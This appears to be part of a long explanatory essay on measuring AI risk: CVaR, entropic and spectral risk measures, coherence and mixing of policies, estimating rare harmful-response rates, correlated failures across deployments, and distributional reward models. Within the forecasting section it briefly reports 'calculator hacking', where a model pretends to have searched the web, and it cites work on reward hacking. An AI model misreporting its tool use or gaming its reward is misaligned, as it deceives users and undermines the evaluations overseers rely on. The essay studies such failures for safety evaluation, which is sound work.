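The weights φ(p) are never negative, never fall as p rises, and average 1. Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight on the worst fraction α gives CVaR, and φ(p) = 2p gives the average of the worse of two responses. Any spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α. It is also a case of Yaari's rule. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that developers could put more weight on the worst quantiles for a medical assistant than for a general one.

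The *entropic risk measure* comes from stretching the scale instead:

e_γ(X) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γX)]

Entropic risk approaches the average harm as γ approaches 0, and the worst possible harm as γ grows. It can also be described using an adversary who changes the probabilities to maximize average harm. The adversary may change them by any amount, but incurs a penalty of 1/γ times the KL divergence from the true distribution. The standard training objective for language models has the same structure, except that a policy maximizes reward instead of an adversary maximizing harm.

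| Rule | A | B | C | B is better than C if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 1 | 2 | 1 | never |
| Average + k × variance | 1 | 2 | 1 + 99k | k > 0.0101 |
| VaR | 1 | 2 | 0 if α ≥ 1%, otherwise 100 | α < 1% |
| CVaR | 1 | 2 | 1/α if α ≥ 1%, otherwise 100 | α < 50% |
| Worst of n responses | 1 | 2 | 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) | n ≥ 3 |
| Entropic | 1 | 2 | ln(0.99 + 0.01e^(100γ)) / γ | γ > 0.0128 |

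Policy A always causes a harm of 1. It second-order dominates C, so it should rank above C. It does under CVaR with α below 1, the worst of two or more responses, and the entropic measure, but VaR ranks C first whenever α is at least 1%. The choice between B and C depends on the parameter under every rule except the average, so a developer who adopts CVaR or an entropic measure still has to decide how cautious to be.

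The measures differ most for harms that are much rarer and more severe. The earlier policy that causes a harm of 10,000 once in a million responses, and no harm otherwise, has a CVaR of 0.1 with α = 10%, a tenth of A's. Its entropic risk with γ = 0.05 is about 9,700. CVaR multiplies the weight of a rare harm by at most 1/α, here 10, and the harm otherwise counts in proportion to its size. In the entropic measure, the weight grows exponentially with the harm's size, so the result depends almost entirely on the estimate of that size, which is very uncertain.

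A developer could make CVaR sensitive to this harm by setting α to one in a million, but then the other 999,999 responses in a million would not affect the result. A spectral measure can combine the average with the worst cases. With 99% of the weight on the average and 1% on the worst millionth of responses, this policy has a risk of about 100 and A has a risk of 1.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. For harms X and Y, they are:

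- Monotonicity: if X is never more than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed harm c to every outcome adds c to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every harm by a positive number λ multiplies the risk by λ.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Artzner and colleagues call a measure with all four properties *coherent*. Under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure is the highest average harm across some set of probability distributions, as in the stress test for CVaR.

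VaR is not subadditive, which means that the VaR of two tasks together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose an agent performs two independent tasks, each with a 4% chance of causing a harm of 100. At α = 5%, each task has a VaR of 0, so a developer who used VaR to test them separately would find no risk in either. But the chance that at least one causes harm is 7.8%, so together they have a VaR of 100.

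A variance penalty lacks monotonicity. As in the earlier example of policy D, a large enough penalty can make a policy score worse than another policy it dominates, because unusually good outcomes also increase variance.

CVaR and the other spectral measures are coherent. The entropic measure is neither positively homogeneous nor subadditive. With γ = 0.05, C has an entropic risk of about 18, and doubling every harm raises it to 108. But Föllmer and Weber consider positive homogeneity questionable, because under a coherent measure an acceptable position stays acceptable however much it is scaled up. Someone could reasonably accept a small chance of losing $100 in return for some benefit, yet refuse the same chance of losing $1 million in return for 10,000 times the benefit. Föllmer and Weber prefer to require only convexity, which the entropic measure satisfies. Convexity means that the risk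 of a weighted average of two positions is at most the weighted average of their risks.

### Mixing policies

Coherence is about adding amounts of harm, while independence is about mixing probabilities. An investor who splits their money evenly between two assets can offset a loss on one with a gain on the other. But if a company splits requests evenly between two models, each user still bears the full harm of the one response they receive. A rule that rewards diversification in finance can therefore give odd results when a company mixes models.

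Suppose a developer judges policies by the CVaR of their rewards, averaging over the worst half. One policy always gets a reward of 1, and another gets 0 or 3 with equal probability. The worst half averages 1 for the first policy and 0 for the second, so the first ranks higher. If the developer then mixes each policy half and half with a third that always gets 10, the worst half of the first mixture still averages 1, but the worst half of the second contains both the 0s and the 3s and averages 1.5. Mixing both policies with the same third policy has reversed their ranking, which violates independence. The ranking reverses because the 3s didn't affect the second policy's CVaR before mixing, when they were in its better half.

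Mixing can also turn two acceptable policies into an unacceptable one. With α = 50%, B and C both have a CVaR of 2. If a company sends half of its requests to each, 0.5% of responses cause a harm of 100 and 50% cause a harm of 2, so the worst half of all responses averages 2.98. A company with a limit of 2 could release either model alone but could not choose between them at random for each request, even though every response would come from an approved model.

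Föllmer and Weber describe a theorem that identifies which tests avoid this. Suppose a company sets a limit on some risk measure and wants any mix of two passing policies to pass and any mix of two failing policies to fail. Under mild technical conditions, the test must then be a limit on the average of ℓ(X), where ℓ is some increasing function of harm, so the company has to stretch the scale. Companies that route requests among several models therefore have a practical reason to prefer stretching.

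The entropic measure meets this requirement and also satisfies independence. The logarithm doesn't change the order of policies, so ranking them by e_γ is the same as ranking them by the average of exp(γX), which is expected utility with an exponential utility function. Föllmer and Weber also cite a classical result by Bruno de Finetti. If a risk measure satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance, and equals the certain harm that an expected-utility maximiser would find as bad as the gamble, it must be entropic or the plain average.

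| Rule | Respects first-order dominance | Coherent | Satisfies independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variance penalty | No | No | No |
| VaR | Yes | No | No |
| CVaR with α below 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other spectral measures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entropic | Yes | No | Yes |

Some theories keep part of independence. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe weighted-linear utility, a theory by Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson in which an outcome's extra weight depends on how bad it is and not on its rank:

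Σ p(x) w(x) u(x) / Σ p(x) w(x)

If C's harmful responses have weight 3 and its harmless ones weight 1, C has a value of −3/1.02 = −2.94, and B is better. This theory violates independence but satisfies *betweenness*, which means that if two policies are equally good, any mixture of them is as good as either. A company could therefore switch at random between two equally good models without making things worse. Risk-weighted expected utility violates betweenness, as CVaR does in the example of B and C.

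### Where should severity count?

Defenders of expected utility can say that severity belongs in the scale of harm. If a wasted minute counts as a harm of 1 and a permanent injury as a harm of 100, the ratio is wrong and the developer should correct it. Once the scale is right, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes counts their severity twice. The policy that causes a harm of 10,000 once in a million responses supports this argument. If that harm is a death, and a death is worse than 10,000 minor harms, the scale is wrong, and a CVaR with α = 10% does little to correct it.

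Buchak accepts that outcomes can differ in value in this way, but thinks that two people who agree on how good and how likely each outcome is must still decide how to pursue their goals. One may want to secure a decent minimum, while the other accepts a poor minimum for a chance of something excellent. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak thinks that what an outcome contributes to a gamble depends on the gamble's other outcomes. Expected utility allows only one way to pursue one's goals, which is to care about the average.

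Part of the disagreement is about what utility is. Buchak distinguishes *realists*, who take utility to be a measure of how much a person values an outcome, from *constructivists*, who take it to be whatever quantity makes sense of the person's choices. A realist can say that Bob values money linearly and that a curved utility function misdescribes him. A constructivist can reply that Bob's choices are the only evidence about his utility, so a curved function that fits them describes him correctly. This reply works for a single choice but not for the Allais choices, which no utility function over amounts of money can fit.

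Evidence about how people choose also favours keeping risk separate from value. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, across conditions that included one where no prize exceeded $4. Rabin's theorem implies that a curved utility function poorly explains caution about such small sums. But these experiments don't show how a developer should choose.

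Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer separate variables for value and risk, partly because a single utility function can hide the reasons for a choice. For example, Kate avoids an exciting restaurant because she might not get a table, while Tate avoids it because he dislikes the food. Both book the same alternative, but a guaranteed table would change only Kate's mind. Similarly, when users reject an assistant's advice, a developer can't tell from the rejection alone whether they dislike its results or the chance that it goes wrong.

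They also ask whether people value safety for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly takes a reckless bet with a client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if they avoid risk only to keep their money, but the adviser has done them some harm if they mind the exposure to risk itself. A developer who takes the second view can include that exposure in the scale of harm, but must then score the policy as well as its responses, because no single response shows how risky the policy was.

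The two approaches also differ in practice. Under expected utility, as explained earlier, reducing the frequency of harmful responses from 1% to zero is worth as much as reducing it from 51% to 50%. Here is how much each change improves a policy if every harmful response causes a harm of 100:

| Rule | From 1% to 0% | From 51% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 1 | 1 |
| Worse of two responses | 1.99 | 0.99 |
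| CVaR with α = 10% | 10 | 0 |

When harm is common, the same reduction is worth less with reweighting, and it is worth nothing with CVaR because the worst 10% of responses are harmful either way. Even reducing the frequency of harm from 50% to 11% would not improve the CVaR.

If each harmful response injures a different person, both changes spare one person in a hundred, and it is hard to see why one should matter more. This is a strong argument for putting severity in the scale. Certainty can bring extra benefits, such as users no longer having to check every answer, but a developer can count these directly. Reweighting is easier to justify when one person, like Bob, faces the whole gamble and wants a secure minimum. Whether it still makes sense when a policy answers millions of requests depends on how the harms add up.

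### Changing plans partway

People with Allais's preferences are accused of inconsistency over time, and the same charge applies to CVaR. Suppose a system sends each request with equal probability to a strong model, which always gets a reward of 10, or to a new model, which can either take a certain reward of 1 or gamble on 0 or 3 with equal odds. Before anyone knows which model will handle a request, the gamble is better, because it raises the average of the worst half of outcomes from 1 to 1.5. Once the request reaches the new model, the certain reward is better, because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is now 0. An agent that recalculates at this point will switch to the certain reward, and the system's worst-half average will fall back to 1. By its own standard, the agent would have done better not to learn which model had the request.

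A variance penalty leads to stranger behaviour. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses an action with a reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the second plan scores higher, so the agent must choose 0 whenever the first reward was 1. It also has to remember the first reward, although that reward doesn't affect what it can get next.

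One reply is that a person or agent can make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. On this view, preferring the certain 1 after the request arrives is no reason to abandon the plan, because the planner already considered that possibility. Developers can implement this by scoring whole sequences of actions, fixing the agent's policy in advance, and giving the agent enough memory to follow it. The reply is less convincing for an agent that replans as it works.

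Another reply is to choose a measure whose judgements of risk at different times agree. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* extends coherence to several periods by adding an axiom of dynamic consistency, which requires this agreement. One way to satisfy the axiom is to apply a measure step by step, starting from the end, but this can produce extreme caution. Suppose a harm of 100 occurs only if two independent safeguards fail, each with a probability of 10%. The overall chance of harm is 1%, so the CVaR with α = 10% is 10. Applying CVaR at each step gives a different result. Once the first safeguard has failed, the worst 10% of cases have a harm of 100, so the risk is then 100. The first safeguard fails in 10% of cases, so the risk at the start is also 100, the same as if the harm were certain.

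The entropic measure avoids this problem. With γ = 0.05, it gives a risk of about 18 whether the developer applies it to the final outcome or step by step. The results match because the measure averages exponentials, and averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once.

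## Do rare harms still matter when a model answers millions of times?

Every rule for weighing rare harm against average harm needs an estimate of how rare the harm is. That estimate is hard to get, and its importance depends on how many responses the model will give. In the running example, policy C causes a harm of 100 in 1% of its responses and no harm in the rest. Someone who asks C a single question will probably be fine, but a company that uses C to answer a million questions a day should expect about 10,000 of those responses to be harmful.

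### What a small test misses

In released models, the share of harmful responses can be far below 1%. The full results of the earlier test by Angell and colleagues, with 313 harmful requests and 10,000 samples for each, show how much a single greedy response can miss:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
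| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the first column, so a test with one greedy response per request can't separate them. Their ranking reverses at about 1,000 samples per request. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful response, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples, so the second column roughly counts the requests whose rate is above 1 in 10,000.

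The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering the original harmfully, but a 19% chance with the worst rewrite. A rate measured on one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to what happens when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

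### How many clean responses are enough?

If a model gives harmful responses at rate p, and its responses are independent, the chance of n clean responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/p. A developer who sees no harm in n responses can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Ruling out C's rate of 1% takes 299 clean responses, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million. After 3 million clean responses, a service that gives a million responses a day could still give nearly one harmful response a day.

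Measuring a rate precisely takes even more runs. For a small failure rate p measured over n runs, the standard error is about √(p/n), so measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes 10 million runs, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*.

OpenAI has tried to predict such rates from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers took users' conversations with an older model and asked a newer model to write the next reply. An automatic grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

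The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. Sample size is a more basic limit, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

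### Estimating rates too low to observe

*Importance sampling* is a standard way to estimate a rare event with fewer samples. The tester draws responses from a second model q that gives harmful responses more often than the real policy π, and then corrects for the difference. With k responses y₁ to yₖ to a prompt x, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) · π(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under q as under π, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a response. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every harmful response that π can, but it is precise only if q produces them in roughly the same proportions.

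With this method, Angell and colleagues matched their 10,000-sample estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, although 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing even one such response. The method requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the automatic judge carry over to the estimate. Some of the estimates are also too low to check against their direct samples, which can't reliably measure rates much below 1 in 10,000. The lowest nonzero rate they list is 5 in a trillion.

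Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to prompts. They generated school math problems from templates, learned which names and numbers tended to cause mistakes, and sampled those more often. This needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. It also revealed differences that ordinary accuracy scores hide. On one template, two models with accuracy above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

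A related method, RareTrap, needs only the model's responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to measure extremely long and repetitive responses, which waste computing power. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that give the most extreme responses. It then makes small random changes to these prompts to get new ones whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats the process.

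For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of responses started at 878 tokens in the first round, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth round, 33.5% of responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found only about one response that long. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, reached 20,000 tokens for 1.3% of prompts.

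These prompts are strings of 40 tokens picked at random from a small model's vocabulary, so they hardly resemble what users write. The results also depend on which small model is used. Qwen3.8-27B's estimated rate of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare models on the same prompts, not to estimate how often users will see the problem.

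A developer may also want to know how a model will behave on far more prompts than anyone can test. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of an unwanted response for each prompt in a small set. They found that the highest of these probabilities, p, rises predictably with the number of prompts, n, because −log(−log p) is roughly linear in log n. They fitted this line to the ten riskiest prompts and extended it to larger n. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of tests on dangerous requests.

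Jones and colleagues also point out that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Their forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, which is doubtful for attackers who adapt to the model. Most of their tests on dangerous requests also measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is much lower than the probability of getting some harmful response.

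### Adding up a million responses

Suppose the harm from each response is independent of the others. Over a million responses in a day, policy A causes a total harm of exactly 1 million, while policy C's total varies around an average of 1 million. The standard deviation for a single response from C is about 10. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of responses, so for a million responses it is about 10,000, or 1% of the average total. On 95% of days, the total is between 980,000 and 1,020,000. By the law of large numbers, C's total stays close to its average, so its variation gives a developer who is cautious about the total little to worry about.

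Measuring risk over daily totals instead of single responses can also reverse the ranking of B and C. CVaR with α = 10% averages the worst tenth of outcomes. For single responses, that average is a harm of 10 for C and 2 for B, so B is better. For daily totals, it is about 1.02 million for C and 2 million for B, so C is better. A developer who chooses a risk measure must therefore also choose whether to apply it to responses, days or something else.

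### Samuelson's colleague

Rejecting a risk once but accepting it a million times may seem inconsistent. In his 1963 essay *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a bet at lunch. They would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused the single bet but offered to take 100 of them. The expected gain from 100 bets is $5,000 and, according to Stefánsson in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300.

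The choice between B and C is similar, because C is better on average but occasionally much worse. The chance that C causes more total harm than B is about 8% over 100 responses, 0.15% over 1,000, and practically zero over a million.

Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake. He proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the whole series. Stefánsson explains the argument by working backwards. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, the colleague would rather not take the last one, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. The 99th bet is then effectively the last, so he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

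This theorem applies to the entropic risk measure from the previous section, because adding a fixed amount of harm to both options never changes which one has the lower risk. With γ = 0.05, C has an entropic risk of about 18 per response. The risks of independent responses add up, so a million responses have a risk of about 18 million for C, compared with 2 million for B. B therefore still has the lower risk, although C causes less total harm on practically every day. Nearly all of the 18 million comes from days on which about 60% of C's responses are harmful. Such days are practically impossible when responses are independent, so a developer should use a much smaller γ for daily totals.

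But many cautious people don't meet the theorem's condition. Suppose that for someone, each dollar below their current wealth counts 2.5 times as much as each dollar above it. They refuse a single bet, because the possible loss counts as 250 and the possible gain as 200. Once they are $100 ahead, though, they would take the next bet, because losing it would only bring them back to where they started. They can therefore accept 100 bets and still maximise expected utility. Samuelson acknowledges this kind of exception in a footnote. Similarly, a developer who worries only about days when total harm exceeds 1.5 million objects to B every day, but doesn't object to C if its responses are independent.

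Economists and philosophers disagree about what the theorem shows. Ross (1999) recounts in *Adding Risks* that some researchers looked for stricter conditions on utility that would always rule out the colleague's choice, while others thought that refusing a long series of good bets showed misplaced faith in expected utility. Stefánsson traces the dispute to the premise that if adding a bet makes things worse after every possible result of the earlier bets, it must also make the whole series worse. Someone who judges the series as a whole can reject this premise, because a bet that is unattractive after any particular result can still belong to an attractive series. But Stefánsson adds that, according to the philosopher Johanna Thoma, most alternatives to expected utility also have trouble explaining the colleague's preferences.

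Samuelson also distinguishes adding risks from subdividing them. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. The risk to each of the insurer's owners falls only if more owners share it. His colleague should therefore have asked for 100 bets of a hundredth of the size, with $2 to win and $1 to lose. When a million people each ask C one question, the company offering C can predict the total harm, but nobody has divided the risk, and each user still has a 1% chance of a harm of 100. If the harm is a loss of $100, the company could divide it by compensating users, at an average cost of $1 per response, but it can't do this if the harm is a death.

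### When responses fail together

These calculations assume that responses fail independently, but a single fault can affect all of them at once. Suppose C's harm comes from faulty updates. On 1% of days every response causes a harm of 100, and on all other days none does. Each response still has a 1% chance of being harmful, so the distribution of harm per response is unchanged, but the daily total is now either zero or 100 million.

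Less extreme changes also matter. Suppose the share of harmful responses is 0.5% on half of all days and 1.5% on the other half:

| Policy, with a million responses a day | Average daily harm | Standard deviation | Average over the worst 10% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |
| B | 2 million | 0 | 2 million |
| C, independent responses | 1 million | 10,000 | 1.02 million |
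| C, a rate of 0.5% or 1.5% depending on the day | 1 million | 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| C, all responses harmful on 1% of days | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |

If each response has a variance of σ² and any two responses on the same day have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total over n responses is

n σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a million responses, a correlation of one in a million doubles the variance. In the fourth row of the table, a correlation of 0.0025 makes the standard deviation 50 times as large as it would be with independent responses. A developer who is cautious about daily totals would still prefer C to B in that row, but would prefer B to C in the last row.

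Real failures do have common causes. Kim and colleagues found that in some of their templates, a single number accounted for over 80% of a model's mistakes. On one template, for example, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. Running the model many times and taking the most common answer removed random mistakes but left these systematic ones. Mistakes tied to particular prompts cause unusually bad days only if those prompts suddenly become more common, for example after a news event or when a trick for bypassing safeguards spreads online.

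Failure rates can also change over time. In the GPT-5 series, Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions and other settings. Such changes are still part of the risk for a developer concerned about total harm, because each one affects many responses at once.

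Shared faults also make the 3/n bound unreliable, because n must count independent opportunities to fail. A developer who tests on only one day the policy that has faulty updates has a 99% chance of seeing no harm, whether the test includes 1,000 responses or 3 million. To rule out a 1% chance of a bad day, the developer needs about 299 clean days or a direct test for the faults.

### The response, the person, the day and the deployment

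A developer can judge a policy by the harm it causes in one response, to one person, in one day or over the whole deployment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure. For C, that probability is 99% for one task but 37% for 100. How serious one failure in 100 tasks is depends on how the harms add up.

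For some harms, the first occurrence matters most. If a model reveals instructions for a dangerous weapon and they spread online, revealing them again adds relatively little harm. The probability of at least one such response in the whole deployment then matters most, so for the same average number of failures, it is better if they happen together. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that gets a million queries a day and has a one in a million chance of a harmful response to each, which averages one harmful response a day. If failures are independent, the first will almost certainly happen within a week. If they all come from rare faults that cause 10,000 harmful responses on one day in 10,000, the average is the same, but there is only about a 4% chance of any failure in a year.

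Other harms grow faster than the number of failures, so failures are worse when they happen together. If a financial assistant gives one user bad advice to sell a share, only that user loses money, but if it gives 10,000 users the same advice on the same morning, the price may fall and hurt other people too. Similarly, a hospital can treat a few extra patients a day but not thousands at once. Between these two extremes are harms that affect people separately, such as 10,000 people each losing $100. If these people are no worse off for being harmed on the same day, the timing makes little difference and the average is a good guide.

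Harms can also compound when they fall on the same people. Suppose 100,000 people each get ten responses a day from C. If failures are independent, about 9,600 people are harmed each day, most of them once. But C might fail every time for the 1% of users who write in a particular dialect, and never for anyone else. Then 1,000 people each suffer a harm of 1,000 every day. The distribution of harm per response is the same in both cases, and in the second case the daily total is always exactly 1 million, so a developer who looks only at responses or daily totals would see no extra risk. If badness rises with the square of the harm each person suffers, the second case is about nine times as bad. To detect this problem, a developer has to group responses by user or type of user.

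Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Because these users have different intentions, Anthropic considers Claude's decisions about how to respond "more like policies than individual choices". For example, most people who ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so it is probably fine for Claude to tell them what not to combine. But some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use its help to harm others.

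This advice doesn't require special risk aversion. If each of the other 999,999 users would gain a benefit of 1, refusing is better on average once the harm from the last user exceeds 999,999. But the exercise accounts only for differences among users, and Claude's own judgement could also be wrong. *Claude's Constitution* warns that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". If Claude misjudges a type of request, it may make the same mistake for everyone who sends one.

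A developer can set separate limits for several units. For example, it could limit the average harm per response to 1, the harm to any user in a year to 10,000, and the average daily total over the worst 10% of days to 2 million. If each user gets ten responses a day and failures are independent, C harms each user by about 3,650 a year and meets all three limits. If C fails only for certain users, it harms each of them by 365,000 a year and breaks the second limit. If it fails for everyone on 1% of days, it breaks the third.

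## What do reward models that predict a distribution of scores assume?

Every comparison so far has given each response one known score. But people often disagree about how good or harmful a response is, and a reward model's training data may include too few similar responses to predict its score reliably. Some researchers therefore build distributional reward models, which predict a distribution of scores for each response. A policy then becomes a two-stage lottery that picks a response and then a score for it. To rank policies, a developer has to reduce both stages to one number, and every way of doing this makes assumptions about preferences.

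### Where the spread comes from

Suppose a user asks about a mole, the assistant advises them to see a doctor, and a reward model predicts that this response scores either 2 or 8 out of 10, with equal probability. The prediction could mean at least four things, and each calls for a different response:

| What the two scores could mean | What a developer can do |
|---|---|
| Half of people value the caution and half find the advice useless | Decide whose view counts, or adapt to each user |
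| The same person says 2 on one day and 8 on another | Average repeated ratings |
| The score depends on something the model can't see, such as whether the user has already been to a doctor | Have the assistant ask |
| The model has seen too few similar responses | Collect more ratings, and be careful until then |

More data of the same kind can reduce a reward model's uncertainty about what people prefer, but it doesn't remove disagreement between people, which is also common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these pairs, the length of the responses contributed to the disagreement in 38% and 44%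 of cases, and an unclear request in about a fifth. Errors in a response contributed in only 14% and 24%, so it is usually wrong to treat disagreement as noise.

Ordinary comparisons can't separate these sources. If annotators choose each of two responses half the time, half of them may always prefer the first and half the second, or everyone may be choosing at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes this distinction precise by giving each type of person an average tendency, from −1 (always the second response) to 1 (always the first). The variance of this tendency between people is 1 in the divided population and 0 in the one choosing at random, although the recorded choices have the same variance in both. Asking each person the same question several times would tell the two populations apart. Even then, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points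 out that forced choices look the same in the data whether a person found the choice clear, felt torn about something important, or didn't care.

Some training methods treat the sources differently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several AI judges to score responses. It gives less weight to a judge whose own rating is uncertain, but when two judges strongly disagree, it replaces the response's reward with the average for its group, so that training neither encourages nor discourages that response. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the model's ignorance from the disagreement among several copies of it, and human inconsistency from the variation among annotators. It then combines both into one discount on the reward. This is enough if the developer only needs to know how far to trust the reward, but the combined discount doesn't show whether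 they should collect more data or decide whose view counts.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't in the reward model's input. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly but harms the minority a great deal.

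They prove that with hidden context and unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats another response picked at random. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If the model's predicted win rate for a response, averaged over its opponents, differed from the true one, changing that response's reward would improve the fit, so the two must match at the best fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards have the same order as the Borda counts.

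A Borda count records how often people prefer a response, not how strongly. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of users slightly prefer one response, with a difference in utility of 1, and 30% strongly prefer another. If the minority's difference is 100, the first response still wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, although choosing it lowers average utility by 29.3. The paper proves that the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the few people who disagree with the majority care much more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons can't identify average utility without some such condition.

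### Distributional preference learning

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. In the *mean-and-variance* form, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the score as normally distributed. The probability that response a beats response b is then

P(a chosen over b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

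where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If a's mean is 1 higher than b's, a wins 92% of comparisons when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 59% when both are 3. The results for one pair fix only the ratio in the formula, so the model has to work out the spreads by combining results from many pairs.

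In the *categorical* form, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The probability that response a beats response b is the sum of p_a(i) × p_b(j) over all pairs of scores where i > j, plus half the sum over pairs where i = j. Unlike a normal distribution, which has only one peak, this form can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

In a simple simulation, each response is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the number is the response's utility for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is twice the number in one hidden context and zero in another, equally common one. Response 0.9 has a higher average utility than response 0.6 but a lower Borda count (0.5 compared with 0.7, by direct calculation). Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count, while the distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the responses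 above 0.8, whose utility depends on the hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In half of it, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. A model trained on both halves isn't given the annotator's instruction, so the instruction is a hidden context. The researchers measured its effect with r², the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. For the mean-and-variance form, r² was 0.89 on the helpful half, 0.77 on the harmless half and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical form, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² on the combined data is good evidence of a hidden context, but the value of r² depends heavily on the shape of distribution that the developer assumes.

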